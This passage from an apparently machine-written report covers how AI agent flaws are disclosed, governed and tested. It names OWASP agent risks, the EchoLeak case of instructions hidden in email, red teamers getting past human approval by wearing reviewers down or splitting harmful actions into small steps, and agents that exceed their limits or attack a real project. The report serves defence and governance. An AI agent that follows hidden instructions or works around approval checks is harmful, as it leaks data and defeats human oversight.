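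Paying the finder does not guarantee a public notice either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for reports of prompt injection flaws in their coding agents but did not publicize the flaws. According to *Anthropic and Google*, an April 2026 blog post by the security vendor Rankiteo, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, updated its documentation and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub first dismissed the report because it could not reproduce the problem, then paid $500. None of the companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

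By contrast, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity of the runtime flaw that did receive a notice at only 1.8 out of 10. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but a deployer can't assume that the worst flaws get the most visible warnings.

### When a vendor says it is not a flaw

A report can also end at triage. Rankiteo describes a dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data. Researchers warned that one of its design choices could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. They wanted Anthropic to change the protocol itself. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was an explicit part of how this type of server works.

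The researchers' best evidence is that tools built on MCP had received ten CVE numbers with high or critical severity, and users had downloaded those tools more than 150 million times. This shows that many developers did not use the protocol safely. It doesn't prove that the protocol is defective, because a tool's developer also decides what input the tool accepts. But a safer default would have protected all of these tools, including those whose developers never heard of the problem. After Anthropic's refusal, each developer had to find and fix the weakness separately. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate of how many were exposed, not a count of successful attacks.

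Disputes are even more common when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. A CVE number normally identifies a mistake in particular versions of a product, and a new version removes the mistake. A model may follow a hidden instruction in 3% of attempts, and retraining might reduce that to 1% without eliminating it. The vendor can then argue that there is nothing definite to fix. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argued early on in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that, for reasons like this, flaws in machine learning need their own disclosure process.

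Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the vulnerability reporting programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of them with only a few examples. Both can be right, because blocking one class is much easier than making a model resistant to all jailbreaks. Either way, the developer needs to receive the report. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

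Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports about jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such agreements could stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers inform other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this because both work on finding flaws in models, but they quote the programmes' published terms.

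### One report for many recipients

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including those that are not security vulnerabilities. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises the system's three parts. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form and follow good-faith rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Developers would promise not to sue these people or close their accounts. Because models with similar training or designs often share flaws, a central body called the Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company and track what the companies did about it.

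On 1 July 2026 Longpre and two colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws that they developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that they first surveyed 12 existing systems and found that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to complete all the forms. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and it produces one machine-readable report that whoever found the flaw can send to many recipients.

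The rest of the proposal has advanced less. FLARE-AI was released as a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for a central clearing house and warned that existing legal protections might not clearly cover jailbreak research.

FLARE-AI's intended recipients are developers, coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center, and incident databases. The insurance company is not among them, so it would learn of a flaw only if one of these recipients published it. A faster route to developers would therefore not necessarily warn deployers any sooner.

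### Speed, reach and lost information

| Channel | Speed | Reach | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research and papers | Co-authors learn early. IBM's first results came nine months after the taxonomy. | Anyone can read a paper, but using it takes time and traces. | The models, tasks and permissions behind a result |
| Shared software | A restriction arrives with an update. GitLab took about ten months to add the option to fail closed. | Every user of the product, including those who have read no research | The reason for the restriction, and whether it is active |
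| Flaw reports | One notice appeared two days after the flaw received its number. Other flaws had no notice. | Users of the named product | Flaws that the vendor rejects or fixes quietly, and similar flaws in other products |

These times measure different stages, so they don't show which channel is fastest overall. The channels also suit different failures. Shared software works best when one restriction helps almost every customer, as blocking unknown websites does. CVE notices work best for a definite mistake in a particular version. The insurance company wouldn't learn from either channel that its agent tends to stop before reading the last page of a policy. It would have to learn that from a paper or its own traces, and then build the check itself.

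## Risk lists, standards, laws and audits

A company that doesn't read papers or flaw notices may still learn of a finding from a list of common risks, a government guide or a law. The lists and guides are voluntary. The new US state laws on advanced AI are binding, but they apply to the largest developers and affect other companies only indirectly.

### Shared lists of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. OWASP (2025) released a similar list for agents in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, three of the project's leaders linked many entries to incidents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

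| Risk | Incident they name |
|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the agent's goal | EchoLeak |
| The agent misuses its tools | Amazon Q |
| The agent abuses an identity or privileges | None |
| Outside components are compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
| The agent runs unexpected code | AutoGPT |
| An attacker poisons its memory or context | Gemini memory attack |
| Agents exchange insecure messages | None |
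| Failures cascade | None |
| People trust the agent too much | None |
| The agent goes rogue | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. They name none for insecure messages or cascading failures, the two entries most closely tied to multi-agent systems, so a deployer has to rely more on experiments for those.

The first entry has the clearest history. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions hidden in outside content could redirect several deployed applications. Zhan and colleagues later tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, and about a quarter of the attacks worked on an agent that used GPT-4. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions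 to an employee, and the assistant could leak company data without the employee clicking anything. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the flaw's CVE number, so a security team can look up the original notice.

OWASP published its agent list six months after that disclosure. Prompt injection was already at the top of its 2025 list for language-model applications, and the agent list added what an attacker can achieve once the model has tools. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its AI governance framework to six of the ten entries, including this one, in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, so a bank that uses the framework can act on the 2023 research without having read it.

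OWASP suggests remedies for each risk, but nobody checks whether a company adopts them. The most concrete change that Sotiropoulos and colleagues report is that GoDaddy, an internet domain company, put OWASP's proposed naming system for agents into production. Most of their other examples are documents and products that refer to OWASP's work.

Microsoft's taxonomy draws more on the company's own tests. Its AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, published the first version in Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). That version relied largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the team added seven failure modes in June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed agents. One is an attack through text or images on a screen. The first version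 barely covered this because few companies then used agents that operate a computer through its screen.

The most consistent weakness was human approval. Red teamers wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In some tests, they stole data or moved to other systems without needing any approval after the agent started. Microsoft describes the frequency of these bypasses only as "very high" and doesn't say how many tests it ran, so deployers can't use the result to estimate their own risk.

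The recommended remedies are specific enough to build. Approval requirements should be stricter for actions that could do more damage or would be harder to undo. The harness should also write each approval request from the actual tool call, because the agent's own description may hide something. In the insurance case, the nurse would see the recipient and the attached files, not just the agent's statement that the submission is routine. Microsoft calls the taxonomy a tool for thinking about threats, "not a compliance checklist", and leaves each company to decide which failures apply.

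Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, starts from what an agent can do. It recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent or call a person while the agent is working. The need for such monitoring depends on three factors:

- **Stakes.** How serious the consequences of a failure could be.
- **Reversibility.** How easily someone could undo the action.
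- **Affordances.** What the agent's design allows, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

The insurance agent handles health records and sends messages that nobody can take back, so the first two factors call for close monitoring. Its fixed workflow reduces the third. The paper gives examples but no formula for combining the factors, so two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent. According to the paper, monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent. An advantage is that the approach needs no new entry each time researchers discover another way for agents to send a wrong message.

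### Guidance from the US and UK governments

NIST launched a programme on AI agents in February 2026 to produce voluntary guidelines, support common protocols and fund research on security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). A concept paper on agents' identities drew more than 600 responses. Eight months later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles.

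Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, which a company can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and has not yet published the practice guide with worked examples.

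These principles conflict with some existing practice. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave its agent the same permissions as the user. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in an August post that this could let an agent reach or delete data unexpectedly. NIST also warned that people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them by reflex, which fits Microsoft's findings. One alternative NIST describes is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

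In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives advice on agents that exceed their limits. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to do so. The advice covers agents built on generative models, including current ones.

Some of its ten voluntary practices set clear constraints. Operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network destinations where possible, and send their traffic through a monitored gateway. Others describe processes, such as drills and severity scores. After an incident, operators should confirm that stronger controls would have caught it, for example by replaying it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Anthropic had already tested its new defences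 against its own incidents in this way, so the guidance partly reflects one developer's existing practice.

The practices appeared less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is fast for a government document. The agencies had earlier work to build on. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May and that a White House plan had called for such work in July 2025.

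NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices may also apply to deployers. They also exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a control incident, because they treat an attacker's text as an instruction. If an insurer's AI agent leaked records because of a hidden line in a letter, the leak would therefore fall outside the definition, although limits on the agent's access and network would still reduce the damage. NIST covers such attacks in a separate draft taxonomy, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

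In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October practices for leaving affected companies exposed. Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, has a commercial interest in the subject. The criticism is partly fair. The agencies ask operators to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. But they offer little guidance to a company whose systems somebody else's agent has entered, and nobody checks whether operators follow the advice.

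The UK AI Security Institute contributes mainly by testing models itself. In its July test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, a failure Anthropic could then study and replay. The institute is not a regulator, so it can't require a deployer to change an agent.

### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore wrote its guidance for companies that deploy agents, including those that buy them from someone else. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework's four parts. Companies should choose suitable uses and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data; require human approval at significant points; test the agent and control which services it can reach; and train its users.

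The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A minister told parliament in October that existing rules on risk management and oversight also apply to agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. The government is reviewing how to adapt and strengthen those rules. The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?* notes that Singapore's financial regulator released its own guidelines on AI risk in October.

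On 14 October the government added a testing kit. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists its four steps: identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine the full record of the agent's actions as well as the result. An AI insurance agent that opened another patient's record before submitting the right form would therefore fail, even though the result was correct.

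The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* links the launch to the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Those incidents may have made companies more interested, but they did not prompt the project, because MDDI had said in January that guidelines for testing agents were in development. The first version therefore took more than eight months. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents advised on it.

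Experience from deployers also reaches the government through meetings. At one event, a bank described how it uses an agent to take on new clients, and an IBM employee said most clients in the region were limiting agents' autonomy for now. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World* reports that an official at the event called such exchanges critical to Singapore's AI policy. National guidance can then spread abroad. Singapore has used its earlier testing work as the basis for a proposed international standard on testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

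### Certificates and insurance

Singapore also accredits companies that test AI. Assessors compare a firm's testing services with published guidelines and check that the firm is in good standing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. The first five accredited firms include PwC Singapore and the testing company Resaro, according to The Straits Times. Accreditation can help the insurance company choose a competent tester, but it doesn't certify that any particular agent is safe.

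OWASP has announced a programme to recognise and certify organisations that put its agent list into practice. The certificate's value will depend on whether an assessor tests the agent or only reads the company's policies. It can also become outdated as soon as the company changes the model or adds a tool.

Insurers could give voluntary guidance more force. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the US definition of a control incident to appear in insurance questionnaires, contracts and lawsuits, and the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If a liability insurer asked whether an agent could reach only approved websites, a company might add that restriction to get cover. Confirming the lawyers' predictions will take actual policies and court decisions.

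### Laws for the largest developers

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Paypers reported in November that New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold.

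| Law | Takes effect | Incident reports | Published safety framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes, for significant incidents | Yes, from 2028 | Every year from 2028 |

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws make developers publish one but let them decide most of what it says. Fisher Phillips notes that California's law doesn't require a kill switch or a fixed set of tests. It prescribes a process instead, so a developer that learns of a new failure can add a constraint to its framework without waiting for lawmakers.

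California can impose civil penalties for violations of SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois addresses this with audits, which Cooley (2026) sees as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

Illinois auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they will assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither of the other states requires such audits. The audit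 requirement begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law in July 2026.

The insurance company in the running example doesn't train frontier models and has no duties under these laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the laws apply to a narrow set of very large developers, "not ordinary business users". They also focus on catastrophic risks, so even the model's developer probably wouldn't have to report that an agent had misread a policy.

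Other companies may still benefit from the published documents, which Shumaker expects to affect how customers choose suppliers and write contracts. An insurance company could read a developer's audit summary before renewing its contract, or ask for notice of any incident that the developer reports to a state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because large developers offer the same models across the country.

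The EU's AI Act of 2024 also places duties on some deployers. A company that uses a system the Act classes as high-risk must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include setting prices for health insurance, but an agent that only assembles documents for a nurse may not count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a deployer with European customers needs to check which date now applies to its use.

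### How specific a rule should be

Specific rules are easier to follow and check than general principles. An auditor can test whether an agent can reach an unapproved website, but needs much more judgement to decide whether a company manages risk well. A small deployer may also lack the staff to turn a general principle into settings for its harness.

Specific rules go out of date quickly. If a law in April 2025 had required companies to test agents for every failure mode in Microsoft's first taxonomy, a company could have complied fully in June 2026 without testing for any of the seven failure modes added since. A law requiring a person to approve every action might have been worse, because companies would have had to keep using a safeguard that red teamers consistently bypassed. The principle of giving an agent only the access it needs has lasted much better, because it limits the damage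 whether the agent misreads a document, exceeds its task or follows an attacker's instructions.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes another argument for starting with general duties: transparency lets a state gather evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology that is still changing. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but only if the state collects the right evidence. Lawmakers will learn little about how ordinary business agents fail from a few large developers' reports on catastrophic risks.

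General rules also make it easier to meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. A requirement to test whether the sandbox blocks a forbidden connection would reveal a GitLab flow that had run without a sandbox, but a general requirement to use one would not.

The best arrangement is probably a stable principle with tests that experts can revise often. Singapore comes closest, with a general framework for deployers and a separate testing kit that it plans to keep updating, although both are voluntary. A US company could get some of the same benefit by writing contracts that require its supplier to limit the agent's access and to test those limits against current risk lists before each change of model.

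## Deciding whether a finding applies to a particular deployment

Even if a contract requires tests against current risks, someone has to decide which findings apply to a particular agent. A finding applies if whatever caused the failure in the study is also present in the deployment. The failure rate will usually differ from the study's, because it depends on many details that the two systems don't share.

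### Six comparisons

The company first writes down what seems to have caused the failure. It then compares the study with its own deployment on six points and asks whether each difference removes, weakens or strengthens that cause.

1. The model and its age. A paper's publication date can mislead, since the models in it may be a year older.
2. The structure of the task. Some work splits into separate parts, while in other work each step needs the result of the one before. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams helped with financial analysis, which divides easily, but not with planning in Minecraft, which doesn't.
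3. Tools and permissions. An agent without administrator rights can't lock other agents out of a machine, even if agents in an experiment did.
4. The budget. Some failures occur because agents run short of tokens, time or steps, and a company that allows more may not see them.
5. The users. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and an automatic score. In a deployment, strangers may write some of what the agent reads, and the people who check its work may be in a hurry.
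6. The cost of an error. On a benchmark, every failed task counts the same. In a deployment, the expected cost is the number of tasks × the failure rate × the cost of each failure.

The severity of each error can change which agent a company should worry about first. Suppose one agent drafts 1,000 reports a month and makes an error in 10% of them, and each error takes an engineer five minutes to fix. Fixing them all takes about eight hours. Another agent sends 1,000 payments a month and gets only 0.1% of them wrong, but each mistake loses $20,000. The company should worry about the second agent first.

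If a difference between the study and the deployment removes the cause of the failure, the finding doesn't apply. If the cause is still there, the finding applies, though the failure may be more or less frequent than in the study. When the company can't tell whether the cause is still there, it has to test the agent on its own tasks.

### The failure rates of 41% to 86.7%

All six comparisons require knowing the conditions of the original study. Writers often omit those conditions when they repeat a striking number, as they did with the range of failure rates that Cemri and colleagues published.

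The 41% is the failure rate of AG2, a framework for building agents, on olympiad mathematics problems. The 86.7% is the failure rate of agents that operate simulated consumer apps, such as email and a music player, in the AppWorld benchmark. AppWorld comes with a single agent as a baseline, and Cemri and colleagues built the multi-agent version themselves. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers list 30 AppWorld runs, so the 86.7% probably represents 26 failures out of 30. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

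The two ends of the range therefore don't show how much any one system varies, or the best and worst results a company should expect. Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates are "not directly comparable", but the warning is in a figure caption in an appendix, while the range appears near the start of the paper without it.

A January blog post by Pan (2026), who is not the lead author of the study of production agents, wrongly presents the range as the failure rate of multi-agent systems "in production". The research paper *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes the same mistake in its first sentence. A Future AGI newsletter article about the work of Cemri and colleagues mentions that the systems ran on standard benchmarks but still treats the range as one general failure rate.

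A company that believes these versions might abandon a multi-agent system that would have worked. It might also feel reassured when its own system fails only 30% of the time, although that rate could be far too high for its task.

### The 17-fold error amplification

People report the figure of 17.2 for independent agents even less accurately, partly because of how Kim and colleagues first presented it. The first version of their study defined error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, so readers could reasonably conclude that independent agents failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. The revised version separates that ratio, which is only slightly above 1, from the trace-level figure of 17.2.

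A proof in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets a general limit on the ratio. Suppose that each of n agents makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and that one error is enough to spoil the combined result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A single agent fails with probability p, so the amplification is

A = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p ≤ n

The teams in the main experiments had three or four agents, so under these assumptions they could fail at most four times as often as one agent. Independent teams even did 57% better than a single agent at financial analysis.

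In a blog post from January 2026, before the revision, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Other writers then changed the meaning again:

- Nino, in *Multi-Agent System Failures and the 17x Error Trap*, writes that adding agents can raise the failure rate as much as 17-fold compared with a well-orchestrated workflow. The study's comparison was with a single agent. Compared with a centralised team, the trace-level figure is only 3.9 times as high.
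- AgentCenter's *Solving the Multi-Agent System "17x Error Trap"* (2026) turns the figure into a count of failure modes, and tells readers that five agents have about 17 times as many as one. Its explanation is the number of connections between agents, but by its own count five agents have ten.
- Zartis' *The Compounding Errors Problem* attributes the 17.2 to "independent, decentralised" agents that build on one another's mistakes. In the study, independent agents never saw one another's work. The decentralised agents, which did, scored 7.8.

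Zartis drafted its article with several agents. One had to trace every statistic to a source, and another questioned whether the 17.2 figure was a laboratory artefact. The figure passed because it is in the paper. Checking a citation this way confirms the figure but can miss a mistake about the conditions under which it was measured, and a deployer needs both to be right.

### Can a list of failures predict anything?

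A company may have an accurate account of a finding and still not know what its own system will do. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that lists such as MAST describe failures without predicting them. An engineer who knows only a system's architecture can't predict which of MAST's 14 failure modes the system is most likely to have.

They also draw on work by Ao and colleagues, who argue that many comparisons of architectures can't separate the effects of coordination from those of information. If a team of agents sees more documents or makes more tool calls than a single agent, it may do better for that reason alone.

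The objection is fair to the list itself, but the research does link architectures to failures. Cemri and colleagues compared two systems on the same programming tasks and found that MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and between agents, but 1.56 times as many in checking the work. They also suggest that the AppWorld agents often stopped too early because they had no predefined workflow. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams lost track of earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams, while hybrid teams had the most coordination failures (12.4%). But the researchers found these links after the runs, so the links may not predict new results.

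Another approach is to cause the failures deliberately. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a study that introduces 15 kinds of fault, such as memory loss or a flood of messages, and measures how well each system tolerates them. Pipelines in which each agent hands its work to the next were extremely vulnerable. Systems that work in repeated rounds were much more resilient, with scores of 79% to 91%. An engineer can use this when choosing an architecture, although it doesn't show how often each fault would occur on its own.

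Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to make real predictions. They ran five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the training cutoff of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. They measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The score has three parts:

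Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The researchers had predicted the pattern of calibration error and resolution for each arrangement.

Three of the five predictions held, which is weak evidence because at least three would hold half the time if each had an even chance of being right. No difference between two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every arrangement had the same token budget, which matters because it raises the problem of unfair comparisons itself. Readers can't tell from a forecasting score whether an agent will stop early or repeat steps.

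To answer this convincingly, researchers would need to predict which failure modes each architecture will have more often, then run the architectures with the same model, tools and information on tasks they had not used to form the predictions. Until someone does this, a deployer can use the list to decide what to look for in its own traces, but not what it can safely ignore.

### How findings age

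Failures caused by a lack of ability are likely to fade with newer models, as the conflicting code changes in Anthropic's game-building experiment did. Failures caused by missing information or excessive permissions may persist through many model upgrades, because their cause is in the harness.

Some patterns carry over to newer models. When Kim and colleagues tested their regression on models they had not used to fit it, its predictions of teams' success rates on web browsing were off by about six percentage points on average. This result is encouraging but covers only one of their six benchmarks.

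Pan and colleagues found that upgrading a model can also break a workflow that used to work, because teams' prompts, harnesses and tests become fitted to the behaviour of a particular model. Some teams therefore keep an old model running alongside its replacement. Practitioners also tend to prefer writing prompts over retraining a model, partly because prompts are more robust to upgrades.

Keeping the old model means earlier findings and tests still apply to that part of the system, but the model's weaknesses also remain. This may be only a temporary solution, since 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, which their developers can withdraw.

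A company can't assume that a more capable model is safer in every respect. In the MAS-FIRE results that Meiklejohn reports, GPT-5 scored 6.3% on faults in which one agent blindly trusts another, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's low score is attributed to its complying too strictly with what it was told.

Researchers can also revise their findings. InfoQ (2026) reported in February that the regression by Kim and colleagues had an R² of 0.513. After the researchers added two benchmarks, it fell to 0.373. The first version had also found that error amplification did significantly more harm on tasks with many tools. In the revision, that effect was no longer significant and was slightly in the opposite direction. A company that had simplified its tools because of the first version would have relied on a result that the revision didn't support.

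The company therefore needs to repeat the six comparisons whenever it changes the model, and to check for a newer version of any study it relies on.

### How results hold up in the field

A recent, accurate finding can still be a poor guide to what happens when people use a system at work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews cases in which researchers measured both the expected and actual benefits of an AI tool.

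The best-known case is a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers finished a simple, self-contained task 56% faster and underestimated the gain. Task structure could explain the difference, although the two trials also used different people and tools.

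The average time a medical tool saves depends partly on how often clinicians use it. Microsoft advertised that its note-taking tool DAX saved clinicians five minutes per encounter. In a trial with 238 physicians, DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time they spent on notes, while a competing tool, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5%. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits. At that rate, a tool that saves 60 seconds per use would save an average of 20 seconds per visit.

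Accuracy can also fall. The health-software company Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In an outside test on more than 38,000 hospital stays, the model scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

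Lobentanzer blames three main causes: people use the tools less often than planned, checking the output takes time, and studies measure something different from what the buyer wants. All three could also distort a finding about failures. For instance, a benchmark can't show how many errors a tired nurse will overlook.

This evidence has limits. Most of the tools assist a person with one kind of work and are not agents in the sense used here, and none of the trials tested a multi-agent system. The METR trial used tools from early 2025, which current coding agents far surpass. Lobentanzer also uses the review to promote his own planning method. The cases are still a good reason to treat a pre-launch result as a prediction and to measure the same thing again with real users.

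### A decision for the insurance company

Suppose the insurance company wants faster results. An engineer proposes dividing the agent's three stages (coverage, medical necessity and risks) among three agents that work at the same time, with a final step to combine their answers. The company knows that in the study by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents working independently succeeded less often than a single agent, probably because no agent saw or checked another's work.

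| Comparison | In the study | At the insurance company | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of that age or older | A newer model | Weakens it, because each agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Task | 57% better at financial analysis, 70% worse at planning | The necessity review needs the policy rules found in the coverage stage | Strengthens it |
| Tools and permissions | 4 to 16 tools | A few tools for searching records | Little change |
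| Budget | About 4,800 tokens, shared by the team | A full budget for each agent | Weakens it |
| Users | Automatic scoring | Experts check doubtful cases and a random sample | Weakens it if they notice the error |
| Cost of an error | One failed task | A patient's treatment may be late | Makes each failure more serious |

Three of the six comparisons weaken the finding, but it could still apply because none of them removes the cause. Even with a more capable model and a larger budget, the agent that reviews medical necessity would start before anyone had established which policy rules apply. It could then confidently review the case against the wrong rules, and experts might miss the error because they mainly see cases with low confidence scores.

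The benefit would also be small, because the nurses can wait a few minutes for an answer. The finding therefore applies, and the company should keep the stages in order. It should not expect a loss of 70%, or of any other particular size, because too many conditions differ.

The answer would be no for a different plan, in which three agents search three separate record systems for a patient's documents. No agent needs the others' results, so the work is more like the financial analysis, where even independent agents did better than a single agent. The final step would still have to check whether any search came back empty.

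## Turning a failure into a constraint and testing it

Once the insurance company knows which findings apply to its agent, it has to build restrictions that address them. Errors that accumulate over a long run need different restrictions and tests from instructions hidden in documents. Accumulated errors happen by chance, so a company can estimate how often they will occur, but someone who hides instructions in a letter can study the company's defences and try again.

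### Choosing a step limit

The formula for repeated trials also applies to the steps within one run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result, a run of n steps succeeds with probability

P = p^n

If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so about four runs in ten fail. In an interview with Chaney (2026) in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, Suman Debnath of the AI infrastructure company Crusoe says that with a 10% error rate per step, a seven-step task succeeds only 48% of the time.

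To choose a step limit, a company can rearrange the formula. The longest run that still succeeds with probability T has

n = ln T / ln p

steps, rounded down.

| Success per step | Longest run that succeeds 90% of the time | Longest run that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 10 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 105 steps | 223 steps |

The common limit of ten steps therefore suits an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, if the company can accept that one run in ten fails. An agent that gets 95% right would have to stop every two steps to stay within that failure rate, and the company would do better to improve the agent or review its work.

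A step limit delays any task that exceeds it. A 50-step task with a ten-step limit stops four times, and if the agent waits 15 minutes for a person each time, the task takes an hour longer.

### Where to put a review

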